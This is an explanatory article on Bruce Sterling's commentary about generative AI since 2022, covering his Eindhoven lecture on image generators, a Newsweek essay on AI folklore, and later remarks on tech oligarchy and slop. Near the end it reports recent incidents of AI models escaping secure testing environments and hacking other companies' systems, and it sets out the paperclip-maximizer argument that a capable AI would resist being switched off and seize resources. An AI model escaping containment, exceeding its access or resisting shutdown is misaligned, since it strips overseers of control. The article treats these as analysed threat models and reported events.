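# Bruce Sterling on generative AI and large language models since 2022

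## Sterling's earlier views and his 2022 lecture on image generators

Bruce Sterling is an American science fiction writer, journalist and design critic who has commented on generative AI in lectures, essays and public conversations since the technology reached a mass audience in 2022. He was born in 1954, earned a journalism degree in Austin in 1976 and published his first novel, *Involution Ocean*, a year later, according to *Bruce Sterling*, the European Graduate School's faculty biography. In 1986 he edited *Mirrorshades*, the anthology that brought a wide readership to cyberpunk, a dystopian kind of science fiction about computers and the people who live among them. He wrote the novel *The Difference Engine* with William Gibson. His non-fiction includes *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992), on law and disorder among computer hackers, and *Shaping Things* (2005), on design.

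Generative AI is software trained on large collections of text, images or sound to produce new material of the same kind. A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a generative system trained to predict text. A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Both are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of values that training adjusts to reduce errors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most mental tasks; Sterling also uses the term "hard AI". Superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. Sterling disagrees with much of the AI industry about whether generative AI leads to either of these.

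### A sceptic before the chatbots

His doubts go back at least to a 2004 talk in San Francisco about the Singularity, a supposed point at which machines smarter than people make the future impossible to foresee. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularized the idea, wrote in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) that events beyond it are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". In his talk, *The Singularity*, Sterling (2004) called it an end-of-history notion that was showing its age, and attributed much of its force to loose use of the word "intelligence". Nine years later his objection was commercial: a Singularity "has no business model", and Google, which had just hired the idea's chief evangelist, Ray Kurzweil, was not going to pay for one (Dvorsky, 2013, *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark*). His claim about Google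 has held up poorly, since a year later the company bought DeepMind, whose founders were aiming at AGI.

Sterling's fullest early statement is his answer to a question the website Edge put to scientists and writers, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). Other contributors included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. In his reply, *Thinking Machines*, Sterling starts from the premise that machines don't think, then uses an argument about gender to reach a better metaphor. Human brains are male or female, he argues, so if software can reproduce a brain's intelligence, it should be able to reproduce its femininity too. Anyone who finds femininity too "mushy, squishy and physical" for code has to explain why the rest of what a brain does is any less physical.

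This is a decent objection to the idea of copying a human mind without its body. It is much weaker against a machine that solves problems in its own way, since such a machine need not resemble a male or female brain. Sterling assumes that machines cannot think, without really arguing for it, and moves on to what interests him more.

Sterling is interested in Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which he calls an "actress machine", an interactive scripted performance that helps Apple to sell music, films and apps. The voice hides a global network that combs through data and catalogues users' responses. He compares it to Minnie Mouse, a charming non-human front for a powerful Californian corporation. He therefore thinks that asking about Siri's feelings or civil rights is worse than naive, because it draws attention away from the owners and what they want. He predicts that future things will be "much,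 much more like Siri" and much less like a machine that reforms society by its own wisdom. This half of the essay holds up well without the other, because the question of what Apple wants from Siri has about the same answer whether or not one thinks a machine could ever think.

In March 2020 he applied the same dislike of the grand term to art. Sterling (2020), in *The Art in Artificial Intelligence*, the abstract of a talk at the Norwegian festival Meta.Morf, called AI a "grab-bag" of different technologies, some ready for artists to use and others nearly ready. He promised four scenarios for their artistic use and listed the technologies: deep learning, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, robotics, neural nets, and even the old rule-based kind of AI. He did not list text-to-image generators. In Wheaton College's announcement of a 2024 talk, *The artistic merits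 of automated statistics*, he said that nobody in AI had predicted them. That is too strong, since researchers had been publishing text-to-image systems since about 2015, but the images were small and blurry, and few people outside the field had reason to notice.

### The lecture at the Evoluon

By the autumn of 2022 anyone with a browser could use image generators. On 25 November Sterling spoke about them in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, at an event that the city's technical university ran with Next Nature, a Dutch design organisation. The event took place in the Evoluon, a building shaped like a flying saucer, where his portrait already hung in an exhibition about past visions of the future. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, so Sterling was speaking when "generative AI" still mostly meant pictures. The Institute of Network Cultures, a research centre in Amsterdam, published the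 authorised transcript as *Bruce Sterling on the Art of Text-to-Image Generative AI* (2023).

He had set out his position in advance in the programme, TU Eindhoven's *AI FOR ALL*. In a single sentence, he calls himself a "hardened skeptic" about hard AI and AGI and says he is very fond of text-to-image generators and the neural networks and learning methods behind them. He then writes, "the stupider artificial intelligence is, the better I like it!", a line that both press reports of the day picked up.

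To show the audience why, he put up pictures he had made with a text-to-image generator. *Debating the dark side of AI*, the report in the university's paper, Cursor, describes four of them.

He had asked for a checkerboard. The result was full of errors, even though a checkerboard is one of the simplest regular patterns, with two colours alternating along every row and column.

The labyrinth he asked for came out without an entrance. It looked like a maze, and nobody could have walked into it.

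The next example was a human hand, which the generator could not get right. It produced four fingers, or fingers in anatomically impossible positions. Part of Sterling's explanation was that people lack words for the many ways they hold their hands, so the pictures the system learned from came without useful descriptions of those positions.

The last picture showed a little boy happily eating a breakfast of glass shards. Sterling complained that the generator had followed the prompt exactly, with no common sense or ethical scruples to stop it.

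He drew a general claim from these examples. The generator "doesn't draw; it generates", and its images are "nothing more than automated statistics", assembled pixel by pixel from probabilities derived from data files. A person drawing a checkerboard knows the rule and applies it to all sixty-four squares, while the generator, on this account, only produces something that resembles the many pictures of checkerboards in its data. He used the glass breakfast to make the further point that the generator has no idea what the things in its pictures do to people.

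Sterling's older texts suggest why he might like image generators better for their failures. In the 2004 talk, after mocking most believers in the Singularity, he admitted to one real fear: "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about". A generator that cannot draw a chessboard poses no such threat. It is also more useful to an artist, because it makes mistakes that no human illustrator would come up with. *Cursor* notes that several speakers found the pictures gloomy and all of them alienatingly strange. For Sterling, that seems to have been a large part of the appeal. In *A Medium That Thinks*, the media theorist Lev Manovich objects that most writers on generative AI treat it as a social phenomenon or an ethical problem and say little about its properties as a creative medium. The Eindhoven lecture is an exception, because Sterling had used a generator himself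 and tried to find out what it could not do.

### How a generator makes a picture

The phrase "automated statistics" is a claim about how image generators work. Most of the generators of 2022 were diffusion models. Oppenlaender (2023), in *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation*, traces the field's move to them from an older design, in which one network generated pictures and a second was trained to distinguish them from real ones. Zylinska (2024), in *Diffused Seeing*, treats diffusion as the key concept for understanding Stable Diffusion, one of the best-known generators of 2022.

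Training begins with pictures and their captions. They come in enormous numbers, and Bolter (2023), in *AI Generative Art as Algorithmic Remediation*, stresses that developers scraped them from the web. The training program takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so the picture is a little grainy at early steps and pure static at the last. The network receives the noisy version xₜ, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise ε. The program calculates the squared difference between the estimate and the real noise, then adjusts the network to reduce that difference on average. It repeats this over the whole collection many times.

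To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards, starting with pure static. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of the estimated noise, and this repeats tens of times until an image remains. A second network turns the prompt into a list of numbers that steers every step. Many systems used CLIP for this, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. At each step, the program usually makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

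Sterling was right about the main point. The network learns which pictures are probable given which words, and a new picture is a sample from what it has learned. But "pixel by pixel" is wrong for these systems. A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once, coarse shapes first and details later. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture rather than on pixels. The compressed version has about one forty-eighth as many numbers, and another network then expands it.

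The mechanism also explains the failures rather well. The training penalty is averaged over the whole image, so a board with two black squares side by side adds little to it, because the error covers a tiny area. A picture of a maze can get every local texture right and still have no entrance, which depends on a gap of a few pixels, or no route through, which depends on how all the walls connect. Hands are small in most photographs, take many shapes, and usually have some fingers hidden. A network trained on thousands of hands with three or four visible fingers has only weak evidence that a hand should have five. Sterling's point about missing words also applies, since a caption might read "a woman waving" but would almost never describe what each finger is doing.

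The picture of the boy with the glass is weaker evidence against the machine than the checkerboard, because here the machine followed the instruction to the letter. A human illustrator might draw the same scene for a safety poster or a horror comic without lacking common sense. The picture is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the system only reproduces its training data. Photographs of cheerful children eating broken glass must be so rare that the training data can hardly have contained one, so the network had to combine a happy child, a breakfast and glass shards.

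### The four pictures in 2026

Malformed hands were the most famous of these failures, and they gradually became less common. In March 2024, a blogger who illustrated his posts with an image generator still found a face and hands a little distorted, and accepted that this "comes with the territory" (Do the Math, *Can't Spell Fail Without AI*, 2024). By 2026 the leading systems draw plausible five-fingered hands in ordinary poses, so counting fingers is no longer much help in identifying generated images. The remaining errors tend to occur where hands overlap or in background crowds.

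No one seems to have published a systematic rerun of Sterling's prompts on current generators, but an ordinary eight-by-eight board is now an easy request. A large maze that a network generates directly as an image is probably still the most likely of the four to go wrong, because one misplaced wall ruins it and nothing in the image generation checks the route. A 2026 chatbot can instead write a short program that colours the squares by rule, or carves a maze with exactly one path between any two points, and the program's output is exact. As for the glass breakfast, the companies behind the main services now filter prompts and finished pictures, so whether the boy appears depends mostly on company policy, and a refusal would not show that the network had acquired a conscience.

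"Automated statistics" still holds as a description after the repairs. Developers fixed the hands with more data, bigger networks and better captions, but the systems still learn probabilities from examples. One of the repairs supports Sterling's view. For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI had a model write long, detailed captions for the training pictures, and the extra words helped the generator follow prompts more faithfully. The image generator that OpenAI built into ChatGPT in 2025 produces a picture piece by piece, which is closer to "pixel by pixel" than the way a diffusion model works.

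Sterling's argument depended on the words "nothing more than", and they have not held up. He offered the bad checkerboard as a sign of what statistics cannot do. If the same family of methods later produces good hands, then the bad ones were a sign of thin data and small networks, and little evidence about statistics as such. Sterling's contrast between drawing and generating assumes that a system trained only on examples cannot end up following the rule behind them. The mathematics does not imply this. A network that has somehow picked up the rule that colours alternate will make smaller errors on checkerboards than one that has memorised many of them, and training rewards smaller errors whatever their cause.

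This also gives little support to belief in AGI. How well a system draws hands is weak evidence either way about whether it understands them, and developers can train a system on a well-known failure until it goes away. It seems safe to make a narrower version of Sterling's claim, that the generator has no stake in the picture. It does not look at the finished maze and try to get in, unless somebody builds another system to do that.

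### What the other speakers made of it

Marleen Stikker, co-founder of Waag, an Amsterdam organisation that studies technology and society, agreed with Sterling about the technology itself. She said in the programme that our brains are not a computer and that artificial intelligence is not intelligent. According to *Cursor*, she also said that AI is broken, as the internet is, and that it is in the hands of companies run by billionaires who care more about personal data than about people's well-being. Sterling had written something similar about Siri seven years before, but in Eindhoven it was Stikker who pressed the point. She doubted that regulation such as the EU's Digital Markets Act would be enough and argued for data commons, a system in which people's data are protected according to public values rather than the market.

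Kristina Andersen, a design researcher at the university, was closer to Sterling in temperament. She had suggested in the programme that people might treat AI as a source of "creative absurdity" instead of a solver of human problems, a description that also fits Sterling's slides. On stage she argued against a crippling fear of AI as an intangible force. She said that AI is a tool and that the danger lies in the intentions of the people who use it. She proposed a spam filter or ad blocker for AI-generated junk, or a compulsory label on anything AI has made. These measures would help ordinary readers at once, which a new economic model would not, but they would not address Stikker's concern about ownership.

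Hendrik-Jan Grievink, a designer at Next Nature, spoke about people the technology leaves out altogether, such as unregistered refugees and old people without digital skills. He had built a questionnaire to measure what he called "technoprivilege". Innovation Origins' *Opportunities abound, but dangers lie in wait* (2022) reported that Wijnand IJsselsteijn, a professor at the university, complained that AI is not explainable enough and that large technology companies profit from the data while nobody knows what becomes of it. The only direct challenge to Sterling's view of the machine came from the moderator, Koert van Mensvoort, whose motto in the programme was that sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence is "indistinguishable from natural intelligence". In November 2022, a checkerboard full of errors was an easy answer to that claim. Within a week people were typing questions into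 ChatGPT, and Sterling's next essay described the excitement that followed as a carnival.

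## The 2023 Newsweek essay on the AI mania

Sterling was making jokes about ChatGPT within six weeks of its release. Every January, he and Jon Lebkowsky, a writer and podcaster, hold a public conversation called State of the World on the WELL, an online community that dates from 1985. They began the twenty-second, *State of the World 2023* (Sterling and Lebkowsky, 2023), on New Year's Day and planned to continue for two weeks.

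A week into Sterling and Lebkowsky's conversation, Sterling posted links to two articles, one alleging that science had become less disruptive and the other that innovation had become less useful. He wasn't sure he believed either, since scientists love to moan and business people love to say business is bad. But he thought both claims fitted an oligarchy, where a start-up has little reason to invent anything if its real aim is to be bought by a bigger company. Ideally, he suggested, there would be no product at all. Someone could have ChatGPT write a proposal for a non-fungible token (NFT), a tradeable digital certificate usually attached to a picture, then "rocket to the moon, pull the rug and cash out". Pulling the rug means disappearing with the buyers' money.

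Half an hour later he wrote about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in much the same spirit. He argued that a failed clock radio is only a dead gadget, but a company that spends ten billion dollars over ten years on an industry that never arrives leaves "a hole in the landscape like a coal-mine falling in".

By 11 January Sterling and Lebkowsky were discussing the news that Microsoft might invest $10 billion in OpenAI. Sterling called this a play to "knife the baby and steal the oxygen", which recalls testimony at Microsoft's 1998 antitrust trial about how it treated rivals. He allowed that the investment probably made more sense than buying Bored Apes, NFT cartoons whose prices had crashed. This was an understatement, since Microsoft's share of OpenAI was worth about $135 billion by late 2025.

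In these posts, Sterling asks who stands to make money from ChatGPT, which is a change from the Eindhoven lecture. The posts are quips, though, and it would be unfair to treat them as a theory.

### Carnival and Lent

Newsweek published Sterling's longer treatment online at the end of June and in print in the issue of 7 July. Sterling (2023), in *It's Here!*, begins by saying that he has seen many computer crazes but that this one is "sheer Mardi Gras". Mardi Gras is the last day of carnival before Lent, a forty-day fast. Sterling thinks it improper to be stern with people during a carnival, and he tells his readers to enjoy it, knowing that Lent, "with all its penance and remorse", is on the way.

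Sterling admits that the name is misleading. He says anything called artificial intelligence ought to be "stark, cold, rational and logical", yet it has won over mobs of enthusiastic new users. He describes the technology in one short paragraph, saying it can write, talk, draw, fake photographs and even make video.

According to the standfirst, the summary printed under the title, the mania will end in disillusionment, "mature regret" and "new monsters of our own creation". Editors usually write standfirsts, so the wording may not be Sterling's, but he makes the same forecast in his first paragraph, where he promises Lent. Neither version includes a date or any measure by which a reader could tell that the disillusionment had begun.

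The comparison also makes the forecast look more certain than it is. Lent follows Mardi Gras because the church calendar puts it there, but the only reason to expect remorse after this technology craze is that remorse followed others. That is a reasonable argument from experience, though it depends on which earlier crazes one picks.

### Roko's Basilisk

Sterling then discusses the folklore of AI. "Folk stories are never facts", he writes, and often they are so weird that they are "not even wrong", a physicist's insult for claims too vague to test. But he says people who are "struck to the heart", including highly technical people, turn to monsters because they need symbols to "learn how to feel about life". The three stories he picks all come from the people who worry most about superintelligence, or from circles close to them.

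Roko's Basilisk is the strangest of them. The basilisk of ancient and medieval legend killed with a look. Sterling describes Roko's as a malignant AI from the future, powerful enough to travel through time and kill anybody who gets in the way of building AI. He compares it to the Terminator films.

The original argument is odder than that and involves no time travel. A user named Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko imagined a future superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible. Every day before it exists, people die whom it could have saved, so it has a reason to want people in the present to hurry. It cannot send them a threat, but they can work out what it would do. If they conclude that it will punish everyone who foresaw it and failed to help, some of them may start helping. The machine might therefore adopt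 a policy of punishing such people, for instance by simulating them and making the copies suffer. The threat can only influence people who have thought of it, so the danger comes from understanding the argument. Readers named it after the basilisk, a mythical beast that is fatal to look at, for this reason. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for years, which did more than anything else to make it famous.

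In Sterling's version of Roko's Basilisk, the machine punishes people who obstruct AI, whereas in Roko's it punishes those who knew and did nothing, a worry closer to religious guilt than to fear of a killer robot. Sterling's version also leaves out the flaw in the argument. Once the machine exists, punishing anyone would take effort and achieve nothing, because it cannot speed up the machine's creation after the fact. To answer this objection, a defender needs an unusual theory of rational choice, in which an agent carries out a threat because others predicted that it would. Even then, people who firmly resolve to ignore such threats give the machine no reason to make them. Hardly anyone who fears AI believes in the Basilisk, so it is an easy target.

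### The masked Shoggoth

The second story, about the shoggoth, concerns existing software. Shoggoths come from a horror novel that H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931. *Behold the AI Shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023), published in The Economist a week before Sterling's essay, explained that they were artificial servants that rebelled against their creators. At the end of 2022 a Twitter user drew a language model as a shoggoth, a heap of eyes and tentacles, and beside it drew the same creature holding up a small smiley face.

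The drawing is a fairly exact joke about how developers make a chatbot. They first train a network to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, after which it can continue almost any document in almost any voice. Then they ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the first network so that its answers score higher. The smiley face stands for this second stage, which is small compared with the first, and the joke is that nobody knows how much it has changed the creature.

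Farrell and Shalizi illustrate the worry with a story about Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. When a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced messages about wanting to be "free" and "alive", a friend in the industry congratulated Roose on "glimpsing the shoggoth". They attribute the meme's success to a group of Silicon Valley rationalists who fear that AGI will displace or destroy humanity.

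Sterling calls the cartoon "a shrewd political comment" in a passage that readers of the community site MetaFilter quoted in their discussion, *Folk stories are never facts* (2023). He writes that the unmasked Shoggoth is the biggest and most necessary part of any AI and that "it has all the power", but its own theorists, mathematicians and programmers can't understand it. He says raw neural networks are too tangled, unstable and expensive to unravel, so "the money is in making a cute mask", meaning the web page, the prompt and the rest of the public interface.

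Sterling gets the mask slightly wrong. In the cartoon, it stands for the second round of training, which changes numbers inside the network. A company could completely redesign its web page without changing those numbers. But his commercial point still holds, because the second round also makes the product pleasant enough to sell.

This passage concedes more to people who fear losing control of AI than any other in the essay. In 2015 Sterling saw Apple behind Siri's charming voice, but here he sees behind the chatbot a thing that its builders don't understand, which is one of those people's main premises. This view is also hard to square with his phrase "automated statistics" from seven months earlier. A statistical system can still baffle its makers, but his words "nothing more than" had suggested that it contained little to be baffled by.

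Sterling then compares the masked Shoggoth to a "horseless carriage" with a wooden horse's head on the front. Designers call this a skeuomorph, a familiar shape that makes a new thing more comfortable. (A Michigan inventor named Uriah Smith designed such a car in 1899 so that it would not frighten real horses.) In his analogy, Sterling says that without the head, it is plainly a car, and that people later stop noticing the car and see the highways, traffic jams, deaths and polluted air.

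The horse's head is the best image in the essay, and it changes the forecast, because the car was not a passing craze. If language models are like cars, people will regret them because they worked and everybody used them, and the "new monsters" will be as dull and as large as traffic. Sterling seems happy to use both images, though the carnival suggests that AI will fade and the horse's head suggests that it will reshape society as cars reshaped cities.

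### The Paperclip Maximizer

The third story began as an example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. In 2003 he described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories, then begins converting space. It threatens people without any malice toward them, because their atoms could be made into paperclips and because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips.

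Two claims support the story. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary separately, so a machine could be brilliant at planning and still pursue an idiotic goal. The second is that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal, so a capable planner has reasons to do both. If the machine ranks its options only by the expected number of paperclips, it gives no weight to anything else that people value and would sacrifice all of it for the smallest gain in paperclips.

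Bostrom later considered the obvious fix, asking for a set number of paperclips, such as a million. But a machine that maximises its chance of having made a million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted correctly. It can always raise that chance a little by checking again with better instruments, so it still has a reason to use the rest of the planet's resources. The worry is that people leave much unsaid in their instructions because they expect whoever receives them to share their common sense. Sterling's boy eating glass, in the Eindhoven slides, is a small and harmless case of the same problem.

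Critics of the technology industry like to apply Bostrom's paperclip story to things other than AI. In the May 2023 MetaFilter discussion *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?*, a reader called Artw wrote that we already have a paperclip maximizer and "it's called the stock market". More than a hundred people marked the comment as a favourite. It's a good line but a weak rebuttal. If markets do pursue one number at the expense of everything else, and people have trouble stopping them, then the pattern in Bostrom's story is real and the only dispute is over where it occurs.

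### The crowd and its celebrities

In a passage excerpted in Boing Boing's *Cyberpunk legend Bruce Sterling tackles the rise of artificial intelligence* (2023), Sterling writes that tech manias are common now because social media spreads them so easily. Even an "NFT South Sea Bubble" can pay off for promoters who sell early enough. In the original bubble, shares in Britain's South Sea Company rose about eightfold in the first half of 1720 and had lost nearly all of that gain by the end of the year.

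Sterling sees one important difference this time, which is that the builders are on social media too, sharing code and business plans on GitHub and Discord. Techniques that Big Tech might have kept secret are "boldly thrown open" as open source, and "mobs of volunteers" are building AIs at fantastic speed. He finds this wonderful to watch, "especially if you're not morally and legally responsible for the outcome". With everyone building and using AI, he likens each person to one more drunk in a happy crowd.

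In the spring of 2023 this was half true. Volunteers were adapting models such as Stable Diffusion and Meta's LLaMA, but a few companies had paid for the very expensive original training, and OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, the strongest model of the time. This weakens Sterling's point about responsibility, because it is much easier to say who is responsible for a company's model than for the actions of a crowd. His essay on Siri had taken the owners into account.

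Sterling sorts the crowd's celebrities by the parts they play. He groups the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio with Yudkowsky and the psychologist Gary Marcus as experts who "might choose to express some misgivings" and will find millions eager to listen. He says Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written a well-known paper on the harms of large language models, get upset at the "reckless, crass, gold-rush atmosphere" and turn to muckraking, which is "also very entertaining to readers". He casts Yann LeCun of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI as the "consensus voice of reason", whom Congress invites in.

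Sterling gives all of them a hearing. He hardly disputes the ethicists' description of a gold rush, and he acknowledges the companies' influence while making fun of their reasonable manner. But he treats the arguments as performances and doesn't say whether Hinton's misgivings are correct or whether the harms Gebru describes are happening.

Sterling's casting is also rough. A month before the essay, Altman had signed the same one-sentence warning about extinction from AI as Hinton and Bengio, while LeCun thought such fears were nonsense, so the "consensus" included two people who disagreed about the main question. Marcus had spent years arguing that language models were much less capable than people supposed. On *Folk stories are never facts*, Artw objected that the ethicists "all got turbo fired" for talking about present harms. This was roughly true of two of the four. Google fired Mitchell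 in 2021 and had pushed Gebru out a few months before, though it called that a resignation. Bender, a university professor, kept her job. Still, the complaint has some force, because a critic who loses a job over a paper is not just entertaining readers.

Sterling is more direct about doom in his essay *Artificial Morality*, excerpted on (Roughly) Daily, a blog of quotations and links. He says of "godlike cyber-entities" much smarter than people, "I take that weird threat seriously". He reasons that nuclear physics had already given people a way to wipe out the planet by the late 1940s, so there must be other, novel ways to do it. This leaves open how likely he thinks the threat is, but it rules out reading "folk stories are never facts" as a claim that nothing of the kind could happen.

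### The headline and the replies

Newsweek's online headline attributed to Sterling the view that AI is the "scariest beast ever created". The beasts in his essay are mostly characters in stories that frightened people tell to manage their feelings. The Shoggoth passage gives the headline a little support, since he describes a powerful thing that nobody understands. But someone who read only the headline would take him for one of the people warning of doom, whom he describes as part of the mania.

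In a tweet that Boing Boing quoted, Rudy Rucker, another of the original cyberpunk writers, described the essay as Sterling's trademark move of first explaining an ultramodern technology, then "*Sneer* at it". Rucker's description is affectionate and about half right, because Sterling sneers at the hype but also tells people to go out and enjoy the carnival, and he seems to mean it.

Readers on *Folk stories are never facts* disagreed about whether Sterling had anything to say. One thought the references would have felt fresh ten years earlier, and that the Basilisk and the Paperclip Maximizer now mainly signalled right-wing politics. Another answered that the paperclip story is about as apolitical as science fiction gets. A third suggested that someone had asked ChatGPT for a late-1990s Wired article in Sterling's style. His defenders replied that the essay was a "good, breezy overview"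 for a news magazine's readers, who were meeting these ideas for the first time. One pointed to his line about the silent pupil whose essays read like Bertrand Russell, which teachers had not found funny for some months.

Two readers there also argued briefly about the technology itself. One said talk of human-level intelligence was premature because researchers, after a decade of trying, still could not simulate a nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons. The other replied that "airplanes aren't bigger birds". That reply applies equally well to Sterling's 2015 argument about femininity.

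A reviewer on LessWrong, where the Basilisk originated, admired Sterling's gift for summing up a complicated scene in a few phrases, and noted with some pride that the forum's own circle had supplied all three myths. The reviewer guessed that Sterling thinks language models are a false dawn and that superhuman intelligence may be possible, but only decades from now and after breakthroughs nobody has yet made. Sterling had earlier objected that machines don't think and, as Dvorsky reported, that a Singularity has no business model, but neither objection is a prediction about when superhuman intelligence might arrive. The reviewer's own bet was that language models are not a false dawn and that AI is now directly on course to surpass human abilities altogether.

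### Whether folklore can be true

The disagreement with LessWrong comes down to what follows from calling a fear folklore. There is a good argument on Sterling's side, and a little probability makes it clearer. Let H be the claim that advanced AI may kill or disempower humanity, and S the fact that frightening stories about this have spread widely. Then

odds of H given S = odds of H × P(S | H) / P(S | not H)

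Sterling suggests that people struck by a startling new technology will tell monster stories whether or not the monster exists. If so, the two probabilities on the right are about equal, the fraction is close to 1, and the popularity of the stories is no evidence of danger. Someone who fears AI mainly because so many people online are talking about Shoggoths should therefore fear it less. But a fraction of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the argument doesn't weaken any other reasons for believing H.

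Folklore can also distort what people worry about. A reader commenting on *Folk stories are never facts* noticed that the AI in these tales is always superb at its job, and thought the nearer problem was software that does a job slightly worse than a person but far more cheaply. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, tracing the harms of today's AI to "reckless experiments motivated by the pursuit of superintelligence".

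The best reply is that a story's form doesn't show whether it is true. Peoples of the Pacific Northwest told stories of a night when the ground shook and the sea came in, sometimes describing it as a fight between Thunderbird and Whale. Geologists later found traces of an enormous earthquake and used Japanese records of the tsunami to date it to January 1700. AI folklore can be checked too. When one MetaFilter reader mentioned Crungus, a made-up word said to make an image generator draw the same monster every time, another typed it into Stable Diffusion and got a kitten and a restaurant menu.

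The Paperclip Maximizer is hardly folklore in this sense. Bostrom invented it to illustrate two claims about goals and planning, and anyone who wants to dismiss it has to show that one of those claims is false, not just call it a myth. Sterling's label does suit the Basilisk, which is far more famous than its argument deserves, and the Shoggoth, which depicts a mood.

Some of this is no longer only fiction. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) calls AI a science-fictional idea from the start, because its builders want to make something that nobody really understands in humans. But Finn opens with recent revelations that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped secure testing environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Software escaping from where its makers put it is roughly the first step in Bostrom's story. Many steps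 separate that from a planet of paperclips, and people can reasonably disagree about how many will ever happen, but they can now discuss actual incidents as well as stories.

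## Company power, slop and a machine that writes poetry, 2024 to 2025

In the Newsweek essay, Sterling had described crowds of volunteers building AI in public. By the autumn of 2024 he was describing AI as the property of a few very large companies. Wheaton College in Massachusetts, where he gave a talk on 23 October 2024, quotes him in its announcement as saying that AI is "big tech oligarchy" rather than "exciting, cutting edge start up innovation".

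He had used the word oligarchy in January 2023 for an economy in which start-ups mainly hope to be bought. The new claim is about half right, and it is stronger on who owns the computers than on where the innovation came from. The best-known AI start-ups of 2024 depended on the tech giants. OpenAI ran its models in Microsoft's data centres, and Anthropic had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. But OpenAI had released a popular chatbot before Google did, even though Google's researchers had published the underlying network design in 2017.

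JD Work, who studies conflict in cyberspace, made the point about ownership more carefully when he joined Sterling's public conversation on the WELL the following January. He thought the largest AI models were fulfilling the old prediction, usually credited to Thomas Watson of IBM, that the world would need only a handful of computers. Smaller Chinese models looked to him like derivatives of the American ones. Less than three weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. Ownership was therefore less concentrated than either man had suggested, though serving such a model to millions of people still takes a data centre.

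### What kind of fiction it writes

Sterling told Wheaton that he was really interested in the literary side of ChatGPT. He wanted to know what kind of fiction it writes and what it will do to language and books. He said he uses machine translation a lot, though he knows it is worse than a human translator and understands nothing. He calls text generators "no authors" and "no poets", but he thinks their output has "the literary merits of something else", which he does not specify.

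Sterling had already invented an artist of this sort in *Robot in Roses* (2017). The Winkler is a robotic wheelchair that has outlived its owner, a Japanese artist, and wanders across Eurasia making mosaics from pebbles and lattices from twigs. Critics take turns following it on foot, and forty-seven of them have failed to explain it. When a scientist tries to have the machine destroyed as a fraud, the critic Wolfgang replies that no modern thinker would call it an artificial intelligence. He says it is neither intelligent nor alive, but is still a great artwork. Sterling takes much the same view of ChatGPT, though he doesn't call it great. When he put the story online in January 2026, he noted that technical developments were turning it into "a cultural relic".

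His question about language has a partial answer. The Wheaton announcement recommends his essay *Preliminary Notes on the Delvish Dialect*, whose title plays on "delve", a word that ChatGPT used far more often than people did. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for this kind of overuse in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They projected each word's frequency in 2024 from earlier years, then identified words that appeared more often than projected. They estimated from the excess that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. The true share may be higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the words it overuses.

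At Wheaton, Sterling also predicted that in twenty years AI applications would have vanished into "the general mush of software" as features of other programs. He concluded that AI "is not a revolution". The prediction seems quite likely to come true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Electric motors vanished into refrigerators, lifts and factory tools, and they changed daily life more that way than they had as a novelty.

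### Slop as a business practice

Slop is mass-produced, low-quality AI output that nobody asked for. The word caught on in 2024, and Sterling and Lebkowsky (2025) discussed it in *State of the World 2025* on 3 January. Sterling admitted that he had never expected the products of advanced artificial intelligence to get a reputation as "brainless, oozy and gooey", then argued that the technology was not to blame.

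Sterling first cited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as evidence that AI doesn't have to produce slop. Hassabis had just shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Sterling concluded that slop "is not inherent in AI as a technology" and called it "a business practice".

His second example, machine translation, is more relevant because it produces text. He reads a great deal of it and says that although it sometimes "hallucinates", or makes things up, it never turns a text into slop. He thinks the worst slop is spammy material that no human is supposed to read, made to attract web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines.

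Sterling knew of people who made money from slop but of nobody who was proud of it. He said that anyone accused of making, touching or believing it would "sidle away", and that people are afraid of slop, whereas they merely resented spam.

The Nobel example is a little too easy, because chemists can check a predicted protein structure against laboratory measurements and nobody has a comparable test for an essay. But AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024, does support Sterling's point. It places atoms with a diffusion model, so very similar mathematics can produce useful chemistry and rubbish pictures.

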